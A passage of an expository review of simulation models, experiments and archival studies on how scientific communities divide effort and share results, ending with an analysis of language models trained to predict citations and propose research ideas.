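Zollman also tried every possible network of three to six scientists. Those with fewer links were generally more reliable, and among networks of six, the proportion of possible links that existed predicted success better than any other common measure. Success did not depend on how unequally the links were distributed. The royal family therefore seems to do harm because it adds so many links, not because it gives a few people more influence than the rest.

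Unlucky results reach fewer scientists in a sparse network. After a disappointing round, about four times as many scientists switched treatments in a complete network of six as in the most reliable network of that size. When only one scientist was still using the new treatment, the chance that nobody would be using it a round later was almost three times as high in the complete network.

Limited sharing also slows the spread of good results. Complete networks reached the truth much faster than cycles, and the gap widened as the community grew, because adding scientists increased the data shared in a complete network but lengthened the path that results had to travel around a cycle. Zollman concludes that neither kind of network is best in general. Communities should share more when they need a quick answer and can tolerate some error than when they must get the answer right.

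Sparse networks also help only when the new treatment is better than the old one. If it is worse, the scientists who try it eventually find this out in any network, and more links help them do so sooner. Suppose only one new treatment in ten is better. With the figures above, changing from a complete network to a cycle would then raise the community's overall success rate only from 98.9 to 99.7 percent, and the community would be slower to reject the nine worse ones. The change may still be worthwhile if the better treatment is very valuable.

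### Stubborn scientists and transient diversity

A later article, *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman 2009), discusses the history of peptic ulcers. Researchers had suspected since 1875 that bacteria caused them, and some had reported seeing bacteria in the stomach. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in the stomach. Most researchers gave up on the idea and worked on stomach acid instead. A Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, began treating ulcer patients with antibiotics in 1958, apparently with great success, but he couldn't get his results published and the authorities eventually fined him. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall later showed that bacteria were the main cause, for which they won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

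Palmer had used a stain that does not show these bacteria well. Zollman hardly faults the individual researchers, who had good reason to believe a large and careful study. But he suggests that the bacterial theory might have gained acceptance sooner if fewer people had read the study or if more of them had been too stubborn to believe it.

Palmer's error came from his method, whereas Zollman's simulated scientists are misled by bad luck, which more trials of the same kind will correct. Other researchers who used the same stain would probably have repeated Palmer's error. Stubborn researchers would have helped only if some of them had tried a different stain.

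To study stubbornness, Zollman gave each scientist an estimate of each treatment's success rate, based on two numbers, α and β. These work like counts of past successes and failures, so the scientist expects a success rate of α/(α + β). After seeing s successes in n trials, she adds s to α and n − s to β. Gabriel and O'Connor (2022), in *Can Confirmation Bias Improve Group Learning?*, illustrate that the estimate changes less when α and β are larger. Three failures in a row reduce the expected success rate from 0.5 to about 0.29 if both numbers start at 2, but only to about 0.499 if both start at 500.

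A scientist who always uses the method she thinks is best can settle on a worse one even without bad luck. In one of Zollman's examples, she expects a success rate of 0.25 from one method and 0.75 from another, but the real rates are 0.8 and 0.75. She uses the second, which performs as she expected, so she never finds out that the first is better.

In the main simulations, α and β started between 0 and 4, and the cycle was again the most reliable network. Zollman then let seven scientists start with much larger values, as if they had already seen thousands of trials. When the maximum starting value was around 3,000, all three networks were about equally reliable. At higher maximums, the complete network was clearly the most reliable. Its members were stubborn enough to keep trying both methods through a run of bad luck, and they saw enough evidence to eventually agree. In the cycle, stubborn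 scientists saw few results and often still disagreed after 10,000 rounds.

Zollman concludes that a community needs *transient diversity*, which is disagreement that lasts long enough for the community to test the better option, and then ends. Limited communication and stubbornness can each provide it, but together they can make the disagreement last too long. Kitcher's and Strevens's models don't include this danger, because everyone in them can see when an approach has succeeded.

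### Where the effect disappears

Zollman had claimed that the ranking of the three networks stays the same however much the treatments differ. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) tested this claim by comparing cycles with complete networks under many more conditions. It varied the new treatment's success rate from 0.501 to 0.7, the size of the community from 4 to 100, and the number of patients each scientist treated per round from one to several thousand.

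With ten scientists and 1,000 patients each, the cycle's advantage was less than two percentage points when the new treatment's success rate was 0.51, and it disappeared at 0.525 and above. The advantage also shrank when scientists treated more patients per round. With 100 scientists and Zollman's original success rate of 0.501, the complete network succeeded in 99.12 percent of runs and the cycle in all of them, but the complete network took 20 rounds on average and the cycle took 1,977.

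The effect fades so quickly as the new treatment's advantage grows because misleading results become rare. Suppose five of the ten scientists try the new treatment on 1,000 patients each and pool their results. They see more failures than successes about 44 percent of the time if its success rate is 0.501, but only about once in 5,000 rounds if it is 0.525. At the higher rate, a sparse network has almost no misleading results to keep from spreading, so it only delays the spread of accurate ones.

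Rosenstock and colleagues also examined simulations by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman in which scientists have a fixed probability of trying the option they think is worse. In a community of eight, the cycle did better than the complete network when this probability was 5 percent, but worse when it was 35 percent. Scientists who explore often anyway don't need to be shielded from discouraging results. Both differences became smaller when the better option was easier to recognize.

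Rosenstock and colleagues advise against reducing communication, even on hard problems. The Zollman effect is strongest when scientists are few, their samples are small and the options are hard to tell apart, which is also when they most need one another's data. Stubborn or exploratory scientists could keep both options under test while still sharing all their results. A community could also set a standard for how much data it needs before it rejects a theory. That would have required C and D in Zollman's example to keep testing after their first disappointing results.

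Rosenstock and colleagues accept that the effect may occur in real science. They point out that nobody knows which communities resemble which models, and that another simulation and two experiments with people have produced a similar effect. Their results make the effect less likely in a field chosen at random, but the problems scientists argue about for decades are not a random sample. If one treatment were clearly better, the argument would probably have ended early, so these problems are more likely to be hard enough for the effect to matter.

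### Scientists who exchange arguments

In Zollman's model, a scientist loses confidence in a theory when she sees evidence against it. A real scientist might instead look for a mistake in the evidence or a way to repair the theory. *An argumentative agent-based model of scientific inquiry* (Borg, Frey and colleagues, 2018) simulates scientists who respond to criticism in this way.

Each theory in this simulation is a branching tree of 85 hypotheses, which scientists discover by working outward from the root. Fully investigating one hypothesis takes 30 days. A hypothesis in one theory may attack a hypothesis in a rival theory, and a scientist who discovers an attack on her current hypothesis searches her own theory for another hypothesis that can defeat the attacker. Every so often she counts how many hypotheses each theory can defend, and she moves to a rival if her own theory is too far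 behind the one with the most.

The scientists work in groups that share all their findings internally. Every five days, each scientist may also share recent findings with outsiders, with a probability that Borg and colleagues set at 0, 0.3, 0.5 or 1. Reading takes time, so a scientist who receives information does no research of her own that day.

More sharing either helped or made little difference. When each group worked on a single theory, communities that always shared with outsiders finished faster than those that shared less, and were about as successful. Groups that never shared with outsiders did worst. Borg and colleagues also simulated biased scientists, who keep quiet about attacks on their own theory. Communities of these scientists were less successful than honest ones when each group worked on one theory.

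The simulations by Borg and colleagues are good evidence that Zollman's result depends on how scientists respond to criticism and what they share, but they don't show that more sharing is always harmless. Borg and colleagues counted a run as successful if no theory had more scientists working on it than the best one. With two theories, an even split therefore counted as success, whereas Zollman required everyone to agree on the better option. They also ran each condition only 100 times. If two conditions each succeed about 90 percent of the time, chance alone will often produce a gap of four percentage points between them, so a small Zollman effect could easily go undetected.

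The source of error also differs. A scientist in the argumentation model can be misled because she has explored only part of a theory, but the attacks and defenses she discovers are real. The model lacks the random bad luck behind Zollman's result, so limiting communication helps less. Borg and colleagues consider the model too simplified to support many conclusions about actual scientific practice.

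### Conformity

Scientists may also choose an approach because their colleagues use it. In the 1840s, Ignaz Semmelweis sharply reduced deaths from childbed fever in his Vienna clinic by making student doctors wash their hands, but other physicians rejected the practice. In *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, Weatherall and O'Connor (2023) suggest that conformity helped sustain this rejection. They modified Zollman's model so that scientists also want to conform to their colleagues.

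Suppose that a of a scientist's neighbors used option A in the last round and b of them used option B. She acts as if option A were worth

k(a − b) + her expected success rate for A,

where k measures how much she wants to conform. The value of option B has the same form, with a and b exchanged. She therefore chooses B only if she expects its success rate to be more than 2k(a − b) higher than A's. If k is 0.1 and A has one more supporter than B among her neighbors, she needs an expected advantage of 0.2. In Weatherall and O'Connor's main simulations the real advantage was 0.05, so a single extra neighbor could outweigh it.

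With ten scientists in randomly generated networks and no desire to conform, communities settled on the better option in 96 percent of runs. When the desire to conform, k, was 0.1, this fell to 55 percent. Everyone still acted alike in 99 percent of runs, but they all believed their action was best in only about 16 percent. Charles Maitland, Lady Mary Wortley Montagu's physician, was in a similar position in the 1720s, when he knew that *variolation*, a deliberate mild infection with smallpox, protected people from the disease but hesitated to perform it in front of other English doctors.

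When conformity was strong (k = 0.5), communities did about as well as if they had chosen at random. They found the best of three options 34 percent of the time, the best of four 25 percent and the best of five 19 percent. Without conformity, they found the best of five more than 88 percent of the time.

Sparse networks do well here too, but for a different reason. With k at 0.1, communities chose the better option in 87 percent of runs on a cycle and 57 percent on a wheel. Where users of the two options meet on a cycle, a scientist has one neighbor using each. The two social pressures cancel, so she follows the evidence. Links do the most harm when they carry social pressure as well as data, as every link does in Weatherall and O'Connor's model.

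Separating a community into cliques can be worse than either extreme of connectivity. Weatherall and O'Connor joined two tightly connected groups by a single link. When the desire to conform was strong enough, the groups ended up using different options in 25 to 50 percent of runs. The person at the end of the link could learn that the other group's option was better, but she kept doing what her own colleagues did, so they never saw evidence from her about the better option.

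Conformity counteracts the deterrent effect of crowding, because each colleague who joins an approach makes it more attractive to a scientist who wants to fit in. If that scientist also wants credit, the two motives could favor different approaches.

People can also copy one another without wanting to conform. *Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman 2025), a survey of the field, explains how this happens when people see one another's conclusions but not the evidence. For example, several people might each draw three marbles from a bag in private, then announce in turn whether they think it contains more red or more blue. If the first person says "red," she must have drawn at least two red marbles. Someone who drew two blue and one red now knows of at least as many red marbles as blue, and will usually say "red" too. After a few such announcements, nearly everyone says "red" whatever they draw,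 so the group never learns what they drew. Publishing data as well as conclusions would prevent this error.

### Confirmation bias

Confirmation bias can have some of the same benefits as stubbornness. In Gabriel and O'Connor's simulations, a scientist who hears a colleague's result considers how probable it seemed given her existing beliefs. If that probability is λ, she accepts the result with probability λ^t and otherwise ignores it, where t measures her intolerance of surprises. When t is 0, she accepts every result. When t is 1, she accepts a result that seemed to have a 25 percent chance only a quarter of the time.

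Gabriel and O'Connor found that a moderate bias of this kind often made the group more accurate. Biased scientists kept working on options that others had abandoned, and some of those options turned out to be better. When the bias was so strong that scientists completely ignored evidence about the option they disliked, the community could split permanently and become less accurate.

Gabriel and O'Connor point to a similar pattern in earlier simulations where scientists discounted evidence from colleagues who disagreed with them. Discounting it slightly did no harm, but ignoring it led to lasting polarization. A scientist who is merely reluctant to change her mind will eventually do so if the evidence keeps coming, but one who discards the evidence never will.

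### Keeping the better option under test

Smaldino and colleagues (2023) argue that any mechanism that prolongs transient diversity will improve the solution a group eventually agrees on. Rosenstock and colleagues' results suggest an important exception, since a community that almost always solves an easy problem has nothing to gain from further disagreement. In his survey, Zollman argues more narrowly that diversity helps when problems are difficult. He also warns that most ways of preserving diversity slow down agreement and that some encourage polarization.

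Greedy scientists provide too little diversity because exploration is a public good. The person who tests an unpromising treatment accepts a likely worse outcome, while everyone who sees her results benefits. Each scientist would therefore rather leave the exploring to others, and Zollman's article on transient diversity gives this as one reason for making its simulated scientists greedy. He adds that science rewards current success with tenure, promotion and grants. He therefore justifies the simulated scientists' short-sightedness partly by real scientists' career incentives, although the simulated scientists care only about finding the better option.

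In Zollman's original model, a single person who kept testing the new treatment and published every result would prevent the permanent mistake. Evidence would keep accumulating, and in a complete network everyone would see it. A funding agency could pay for this work without restricting anyone's access to information. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* recommends a related policy, in which funding bodies coordinate the topics scientists work on. It rejects some other mechanisms as impractical or unethical.

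Credit might achieve the same thing without an agency. Zollman presented limited communication as an alternative to Kitcher's solution because it does not require anyone to work on a theory she thinks is probably false. But his four researchers would also do better if they wanted a prize. Suppose those working on the treatment that turns out to be better split a prize equally. After the two discouraging results, D gives the new treatment a 46 percent chance of being better. Her expected share of the prize is 0.46 if she works on it alone and 0.13 if she joins the other three on the old treatment. She stays, and none of the others gains by joining her, so the community keeps one person on the better treatment even though everyone has seen all the data and thinks the old one is probably better.

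D stays because she knows her colleagues have left. If she thought two of them were still working on the new treatment, she would expect a share of 0.15 there and 0.27 on the old one, and she would leave too.

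## Experiments with people and records of real research

The models' relevance to real scientists depends partly on facts the modelers had to assume, such as how readily people copy a successful colleague and how much a runner-up loses. Psychologists and network researchers study copying by having volunteers play short problem-solving games in the laboratory. Economists and sociologists use archives of research to measure how much scientists lose by finishing second and how often they pursue unfamiliar research. Neither kind of study tests a whole model, because the volunteers don't compete for credit and the archives don't record what each scientist knew about her colleagues' plans.

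### Groups that share everything and groups that share less

In *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018) asked groups of three to find the shortest round trip through 25 cities on a map. Each person had 17 rounds of up to 50 seconds and saw the exact length of every route they submitted. Some participants also saw their partners' latest routes in every round, some in every third round, and some never.

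In the table, a near miss is a route with 22 or 23 of its 25 legs correct, in a group that has not yet found the shortest route.

| How often participants saw their partners' routes | Every round | Every third round | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials in which the group found the shortest route | 33.3% | 48.3% | 44.1% |
| Different routes the group tried | 21.4 | 27.5 | 30.5 |
| Rounds in which a participant had a near miss | 18.5% | 10.6% | 8.0% |
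| Near misses that the participant then improved | 2.9% | 8.9% | 7.1% |

People who shared constantly often found a route close to the best one and then kept it. After adjusting for the difficulty of the map and the participants' skill, the odds of finding the shortest route were about 2.5 times as high with occasional sharing as with constant sharing. The difference in those odds between occasional sharing and no sharing could easily be due to chance. The average route, however, was clearly better with occasional sharing than with none, and as good as with constant sharing.

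In further trials, participants could reload their own best route with one click. They tried 20 to 29 percent fewer routes than before, and the differences between the three conditions almost disappeared, with participants in each finding the shortest route in 38 or 39 percent of trials. So a person's own earlier work can hinder her much as her colleagues' work can.

Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, found a larger effect in a game where each discovery depends on earlier ones. They asked 144 students in Montpellier to mix ingredients, three at a time, into a remedy for an imaginary virus. Two of the 56 possible starting mixtures each unlocked a new ingredient that opened a separate line of improvement. A player could find three new ingredients along either line, but to go further she had to combine the third ingredient from one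 line with the third from the other.

In twelve fully connected groups of six, players saw all members' remedies after each of 72 trials. In twelve partially connected groups, players worked in pairs for 36 trials and then took turns visiting other pairs for three trials at a time. Ten of the fully connected groups reached the third ingredient on one line, but none reached it on both. Seven of the partially connected groups reached it on both lines, and all seven then combined the two. If the conditions were equally good, a difference this large would occur only about once in 200 experiments.

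The fully connected groups were ahead at first, but on average they produced their best remedy after 35 trials and never improved on it. Five partially connected groups also failed. In three of them, all the pairs had chosen the same line, which is about what coin tosses would produce. In the other two, pairs began on different lines, but those that were behind copied the leaders after a visit, and the whole group ended up on one line.

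In *Collaborative learning in networks*, Mason and Watts (2012) found the opposite in 256 web experiments with groups of 16. Participants searched a two-dimensional map for the most rewarding position. According to *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, a later simulation study, they compared eight networks, and those that spread information quickly did better than the slower ones. Yet the map had several peaks of different heights, and slow networks had done better on this kind of problem in earlier simulations.

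### Why the experiments disagree

Derex and Boyd attribute the disagreement to the tasks. On Mason and Watts's map, a player could move from any position to any other, so a group stuck on a lower peak could still reach the higher one with one lucky guess. In the remedy game, a player far along one line had to accept much lower scores for several steps before the other line could produce better ones. Early agreement therefore does more harm when changing direction is slow and brings large losses at first. Much laboratory research is probably like this, since a chemist who has spent years learning one method can't immediately do leading work with another.

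In earlier experiments, reported in *Propagation of innovations in networked groups* (Mason, Jones and Goldstone, 2008), participants guessed numbers and saw their neighbors' guesses and scores. The best network depended on the kind of problem. People in a group also tended to converge on similar answers even when a different answer was just as good. Such a tendency can leave an approach untested even though nobody has evidence against it.

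It also matters whether people can combine partial solutions. A route that is too long overall may still contain a useful stretch that the best route so far lacks. In the study by Bernstein and colleagues, even the person with the best route in her group improved it most when she saw the others' routes after a period apart, because by then they had tried something different that she could learn from. Bernstein and colleagues would not expect this benefit on a problem where similar solutions differ arbitrarily in quality, because borrowing part of another solution would not help.

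How people copy one another also matters. Players in the remedy game adopted a useful new ingredient within two trials of its discovery almost 70 percent of the time. *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* reproduces the advantages of both fast and slow networks by changing only the rule simulated people use to learn from one another. In another simulation, *Copy or collaborate?*, groups collaborate on new solutions for some of ten rounds and copy the best one in the remaining rounds. After even one round of collaboration, a fully connected group does better than one connected in a line, both on average and in its best solution. So people can talk freely without agreeing too soon, if they don't start by copying.

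In the experiment closest to real research, Brackbill and Centola (2020, *Impact of network structure on collective learning*) ran 16 competitions among data scientists working on difficult statistical modeling problems. Groups whose networks spread information more slowly consistently found better solutions. But the participants adopted a solution only if it was better than their own. This rule is sensible for an individual, but fast sharing is most dangerous when people follow it, because nobody temporarily moves to a worse solution.

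These experiments support the general idea that a group can agree too early, but they don't test the mechanism behind the Zollman effect. People in the route and remedy games saw exact scores, so an unlucky run of results could not mislead them. The effect in Zollman's simulations would also be hard to detect in a laboratory. To have a good chance of distinguishing success rates of 97 and 89 percent, an experimenter would need about 160 groups for each network, or more than 3,000 people in total with groups of ten.

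The participants also had little reason to avoid one another's solutions. Bernstein and colleagues paid them 50 cents for each round in which they submitted the shortest route, whether they had found it or copied it. Under the priority rule, a scientist who copied a result would get little or no credit. Scientists who want credit would therefore probably copy finished results less readily than the participants did, although they might still copy a method and apply it to something new.

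The stakes were also small. The route game typically paid $15 to $23, and the remedy game lasted about half an hour and paid about €15 on average. A player who wasted ten rounds on a bad idea lost very little, but a young scientist who wastes three years on one may lose her career. Higher stakes might make real scientists more cautious than the players, or more eager to gamble if there are only a few jobs to win, and the games can't show which.

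### What second place costs

The models of Kitcher and Strevens assume that the winner takes all or nearly all the credit. Testing this assumption requires finding teams that made the same discovery at nearly the same time, including losers who never published. This is possible in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other molecules. Two teams studying the same protein are looking for the same answer, and researchers deposit their results in a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, usually before their articles appear.

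In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) used the archive to identify races in which separate teams had solved the same structure before the first result became public. The team that published second was "scooped." Because the archive also contains structures that never led to an article, Hill and Stein could see whether scooped teams gave up on publishing.

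Scooped teams received 21 percent fewer citations than the winners. They were also nearly 20 percent less likely to publish in a top journal, according to Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don't Want to Get Scooped—and It's Hurting Science*. But in a 2023 draft of their article, Hill and Stein estimated that scooped teams were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish at all, and concluded that these races are not winner-take-all. If the winner's article receives 100 citations, the loser's receives about 79, or 44 percent of their combined total.

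The penalty may be larger for teams that drop out earlier. A team that abandons its project when it hears that a rival has finished may lose years of work, but the data don't count it as a loser because it never deposits a structure. Losing teams may also miss rewards other than citations and journal placement, since a prize committee might honor only the winner. The penalty could be harsher in a field where a second result adds less than a second structure does.

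Credit for runners-up could make the division of labor better or worse, depending on which approach the runners-up took. In the version of the ten-scientist example where both approaches can succeed independently, all ten stayed on the favorite when the whole prize went to the faster approach. If the slower approach still earns 79 percent of the prize when it succeeds, two scientists move to the long shot, because coming second no longer leaves them with nothing. The community's chance of at least one success then rises from 0.570 to 0.607, compared with 0.611 under the best possible division.

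Credit for runners-up on the *same* approach has the opposite effect. If everyone on a successful approach finished the work and received some credit, each scientist would lose less to colleagues, so crowding would be a weaker deterrent. In the original example, where at most one approach can succeed, a consolation prize worth 5 percent of the full one would keep all ten scientists on the favorite. Each would expect 0.083 of the full prize by staying, compared with 0.078 by moving alone to the long shot.

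The races that Hill and Stein measured are closer to this second case, since the teams were solving the same structure and often used similar techniques. Their result therefore counts against Kitcher's explanation of how credit spreads scientists across approaches, at least in this field. It doesn't refute the explanation, because most people on a crowded approach may never finish, and the tenth team to solve a structure would presumably get much less than 79 percent of the credit.

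Even a moderate penalty for publishing second can make scientists hurry. *Race to the Bottom*, by Hill and Stein, models scientists choosing how long to work on a project. More time improves the result but increases the risk that somebody else publishes first. The projects with the greatest scientific potential attract the most competitors, so the model predicts that scientists will rush these projects most and do them worst.

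Records from structural biology are consistent with this prediction. Stein (2021) reports in her doctoral thesis that structures with higher potential attracted more competition and that scientists finished them faster and at lower quality. These relationships were weaker among scientists whose jobs made them less concerned with publication and priority. That difference is some evidence that racing lowers quality, rather than important proteins just being harder to study well. It isn't conclusive, because scientists in such jobs may also differ in their equipment or in how they choose projects.

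The pattern supports the models' assumption that expected credit draws scientists toward promising work. But Kitcher's model counts only whether an approach succeeds, so the number of competitors doesn't affect the value of a discovery. If competition lowers the quality of the result, each additional scientist on a popular problem harms the community in a way that Kitcher's return functions omit.

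### Familiar and unfamiliar research in biomedicine

Structural biologists in a race have already chosen the same problem. To study how scientists choose problems, Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans built a network from about 6.5 million biomedical abstracts in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013; journal version 2015). Each point in the network is a chemical, and a link joins two chemicals that have appeared in the same article. A new article can repeat a known link, add a link between two known chemicals, or introduce a chemical that nobody has studied before. Foster and colleagues call the last of these a jump.

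Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8 percent of the links in new articles were repeats, 12.4 percent were new links between known chemicals, and 1.8 percent were jumps. These shares hardly changed, although the number of possible but unreported links grew from 22 to 188 times the number of known ones. Foster and colleagues infer that scientists were not taking full advantage of the growing opportunities.

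The stable shares are weak evidence of neglect on their own. By 2008 the network contained about 181,000 chemicals, which can form about 16 billion pairs, and most of those pairs are probably not worth studying. The number of pairs also grows roughly with the square of the number of chemicals, so no research workforce could keep pace.

A repeat can also be original work. UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015) describes scientists as six times more likely to do "repeat" research than studies that create new links, but that ratio counts links rather than studies. An article that mentions ten chemicals contributes 45 links, so one original finding can come with 44 repeats. A new experiment on a familiar pair of chemicals also counts as a repeat, as does a replication that the field badly needs.

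The comparison of rewards is more informative because Foster and colleagues classified whole articles for it. Articles with only repeated links received an average of 8.38 citations, those with at least one new link 11.00, and those with a new chemical 12.90. Citations to the less common kinds of work also varied more.

Foster and colleagues then asked how often a risky project would have to succeed for a scientist who wants citations to be indifferent between the three kinds. Expected citations are the chance of publishing multiplied by the average for published work, so the condition is

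8.38 × p(repeat) = 11.00 × p(new) = 12.90 × p(jump).

This is a credit equilibrium with citations as the credit. If 80 percent of conservative projects lead to a publication, for example, 61 percent of projects with new links and 52 percent of jumps would have to lead to one. Foster and colleagues think risky projects are unlikely to succeed this often, and conclude that citations alone don't make up for the risk.

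That conclusion rests on a judgment about failure rates, because Foster and colleagues had no data on projects that failed. The averages may also overstate the benefit of risky work. If the most able scientists choose it more often, part of its citation advantage comes from their ability, and an ordinary scientist would gain less from the same choice. This would make the conservative choice even more attractive for her and would fit Gross and Bergstrom's explanation of why scientists are cautious.

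Some scientists take the risk anyway, and Foster and colleagues suggest that they hope for exceptional recognition. Winners of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry had a larger share of new chemicals and new links in their articles than scientists in general. Prizes may therefore keep some scientists doing unfamiliar work that they wouldn't do for ordinary citations alone. However, winners might also have had unusual ability or secure funding, so the comparison can't show that other scientists would have won prizes by taking more risks.

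None of this establishes how much risk would be best for the community. Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues (2015) addressed that question in *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery* by treating science as a sequence of experiments that uncovers a network. They used millions of biomedical articles to work out how scientists had chosen their experiments, and compared those choices with the strategies they estimated would have uncovered the network most efficiently.

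Rzhetsky and colleagues found that biomedical scientists mostly studied central, important molecules and those closely connected to them. This probably helped their careers, but it slowed discovery, especially in mature fields. According to UChicago Medicine, the researchers tested thousands of strategies on a supercomputer and counted how many experiments each needed. The efficient strategies involved more adventurous experiments and more distant connections as a field aged, whereas real fields concentrated more heavily on well-studied molecules.

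A conservative strategy can work well in a young field, where many nearby experiments reveal something new. Later, when most of the easy links are known, scientists who stay close to the center repeat one another's work. Publishing failed experiments would speed up discovery, since a team that doesn't know about a failure may repeat it. Evans proposes rewarding whole groups, or funding individual scientists rather than projects, so they can balance a risky project against safer ones.

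Of the evidence covered here, these findings come closest to directly measuring how badly a real community divides its effort, and they agree with the models in which credit makes scientists too cautious. But the network is built from published articles and patents, so it leaves out relationships that nobody has tested, and the comparison doesn't reward a strategy that would have found them. The records also make it hard to tell a neglected opportunity from an idea that scientists rejected for good reasons, or tried without success and never reported.

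Kitcher's story of the chemists who all used X-rays shows how serious this omission can be. A complete archive of their articles would contain thousands of X-ray photographs but no attempts to build a model, so readers could not learn from it that building one would have worked.

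## AI models trained to predict which research earns credit

Credit predictors learn from the same kind of archive, one that contains published papers and their citation counts but no record of abandoned projects. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026), Tong, Li and colleagues describe one such predictor, Scientific Judge, and a second model, Scientific Thinker, which learns to propose research that the Judge rates highly. They released the article in March 2026 and later revised it with new data and tests.

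### Learning to pick the more cited paper

Tong and colleagues started with 2.1 million papers posted through 2024 on arXiv, a public archive used mainly by physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists. Citation counts depend heavily on a paper's field and age, so they paired papers from the same subfield and about the same date. They kept a pair only if the more cited paper led by at least eight citations and by at least 30 percent of its own count. This produced 696,758 pairs in the first version and 720,341 in the revision, 83 percent of which come from physics.

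The Judge is a language model that reads the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers, writes out its reasoning, and predicts which paper has more citations. Tong and colleagues trained it with *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. For each pair, the model produces eight answers, each scored 1 if correct and 0 if not. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely.

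In the tests, the Judge compared each pair in both orders and had to be right both times. Random guessing would therefore score 25 percent, and always naming the first paper would score zero. The best Judge in the first version scored 83.7 percent, compared with 75.7 percent for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a much larger general-purpose model.

That lead had nearly disappeared by the revision. The best Judge scored 82.7 percent on 1,000 pairs and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 81.6 percent, a difference that chance could easily produce. GPT-5.4 led in computer science, by 87.5 to 83.5 percent. Training on citations clearly helped, since the model behind the best Judge scored 69.7 percent without it. But a strong general model can now do about as well as the best Judge.

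The test pairs were also fairly easy. In each pair, the more cited paper had at least twice as many citations as the other, and at least 32 more. Scientists choosing between two promising projects usually face a smaller difference.

In the first version, the Judges scored lower on 514 pairs of papers from 2025, the year after the training data end. In the revision, which uses 904 pairs from that year, the size of the drop depends on the underlying model. Four Judges built on an older family of models lost about seven or eight percentage points, while the best Judge scored 83.1 percent and did not drop. It scored 81.4 percent on papers released after its underlying model, so it can't have memorized them. But those papers had been out for less than eleven months when Tong and colleagues counted their citations, so the test measures early attention, which may not last.

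The Judge has probably learned something more specific than the popularity of a topic or the prestige of a university. When Tong and colleagues matched papers on similar topics and, separately, papers linked to the same computer scientist, training still raised accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points.

### A tournament of ideas

Scientific Thinker starts from a *seed paper* and writes the title and abstract of a follow-up study. Tong and colleagues trained it on 4,000 highly cited papers from the first seven months of 2025. For each seed paper the Thinker proposes eight ideas, and a small version of the Judge compares every idea with every other, which takes 28 comparisons. The reward for idea i is the share of its seven contests that it wins:

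rᵢ = (1/7) × Σ s(i, j), summed over the other seven ideas j,

where s(i, j) is 1 if the Judge picks i over j and 0 otherwise. GRPO then makes ideas with above-average win rates more likely.

Tong and colleagues evaluated the Thinker by asking three general-purpose language models to vote on which of two ideas would have more impact, the Thinker's or one from the same model before training. The larger Thinker won 81.5 percent of these votes and the smaller one 76.5 percent. For seed papers from later in 2025, the figures were 83.0 and 76.0 percent. Against ideas from the three voting models themselves, the larger Thinker won 54.2 percent on average, up from 30.3 percent before training.

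Nobody carried out any of these ideas, so the win rates show only that language models prefer them. The voting models also received the same instructions the Judge had used during training. Tong and colleagues defend the panel by noting that it picks the more cited of two real papers 84.4 percent of the time. However, that test used abstracts of finished work, and the result may not apply to abstracts of untested ideas, which can claim any outcome.

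Another of their experiments suggests that citations account for only part of the improvement. They trained a second Thinker using an ordinary language model, not trained on citations, as the judge. This Thinker won 73.0 percent of the votes against its untrained version, 23 percentage points above an even score. The larger Thinker had exceeded an even score by 31.5 points, so about 23 of those points were available without citation data. The Thinker may have learned partly to write the kind of abstract that language models favor.

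### The missing crowding term

Tong and colleagues define the impact of a paper p as the total number of citations it can expect over all future years:

I(p) = Σ E[cₜ(p)],

where cₜ(p) is the number of new citations in year t. They define the Thinker's ability as the average impact of its ideas over all seed papers s:

E[I(Thinker(s))].

In Kitcher's model, a chemist expects credit of p(n)/n, where n is the number of people working on her approach. Her expected credit falls as n grows, but neither formula above contains n. Suppose ten copies of the Thinker receive the same seed paper and all propose an idea that would earn 100 citations if one team pursued it. The objective scores each proposal at 100, for a total of 1,000. If the ten teams had to share the 100 citations, each would get 10, and any one of them would do better with a different idea that would earn 30, but the objective would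 still score the popular idea at 100 and the different one at 30.

The objective favors repetition. If the Thinker proposes idea i with probability πᵢ, its expected score for a seed paper is the weighted average of the ideas' ratings, Σ πᵢI(i). Giving any probability to a lower-rated idea reduces this average, so the Thinker does best by proposing the highest-rated idea every time.

Tong and colleagues' definition arguably covers crowding, because it lets a paper's citations depend on its "temporal context." A correct forecast for the tenth paper on the same idea would therefore be low. But the Judge cannot make that forecast, because it gets no information about how many other teams are working on either idea. During the tournament it receives two titles and abstracts, with an instruction to suppose that both papers appear at the same time.

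The training data partly reflects past crowding. Scooped papers receive fewer citations, for example, so a predictor might learn to predict less credit for kinds of work that often get scooped. This lower prediction would reflect the usual number of competitors in the past and would stay the same if a thousand agents took up the idea tomorrow. The predictor could even learn to favor crowded topics, because they also have more people who might cite a new paper.

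The objective also omits the risk of failure, because the Judge was trained only on published papers and the Thinker presents each idea as an abstract. Given Foster and colleagues' citation averages, a predictor that ignored failure would always rank work on a new chemical highest. Ignoring failure probably makes the Thinker's proposals bolder than a career-minded scientist's would be, but it doesn't make them different from one another.

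### Why ranking ideas within a group does not spread them out

The tournament seems to bring competition back, because an idea's reward depends on the other seven ideas. In an invented example, the Judge always picks idea X over idea Y and is equally likely to pick either of two copies of the same idea.

| Copies of X among the eight ideas | Expected win rate of each copy of X | Expected win rate if one copy were Y instead |
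|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| 7 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

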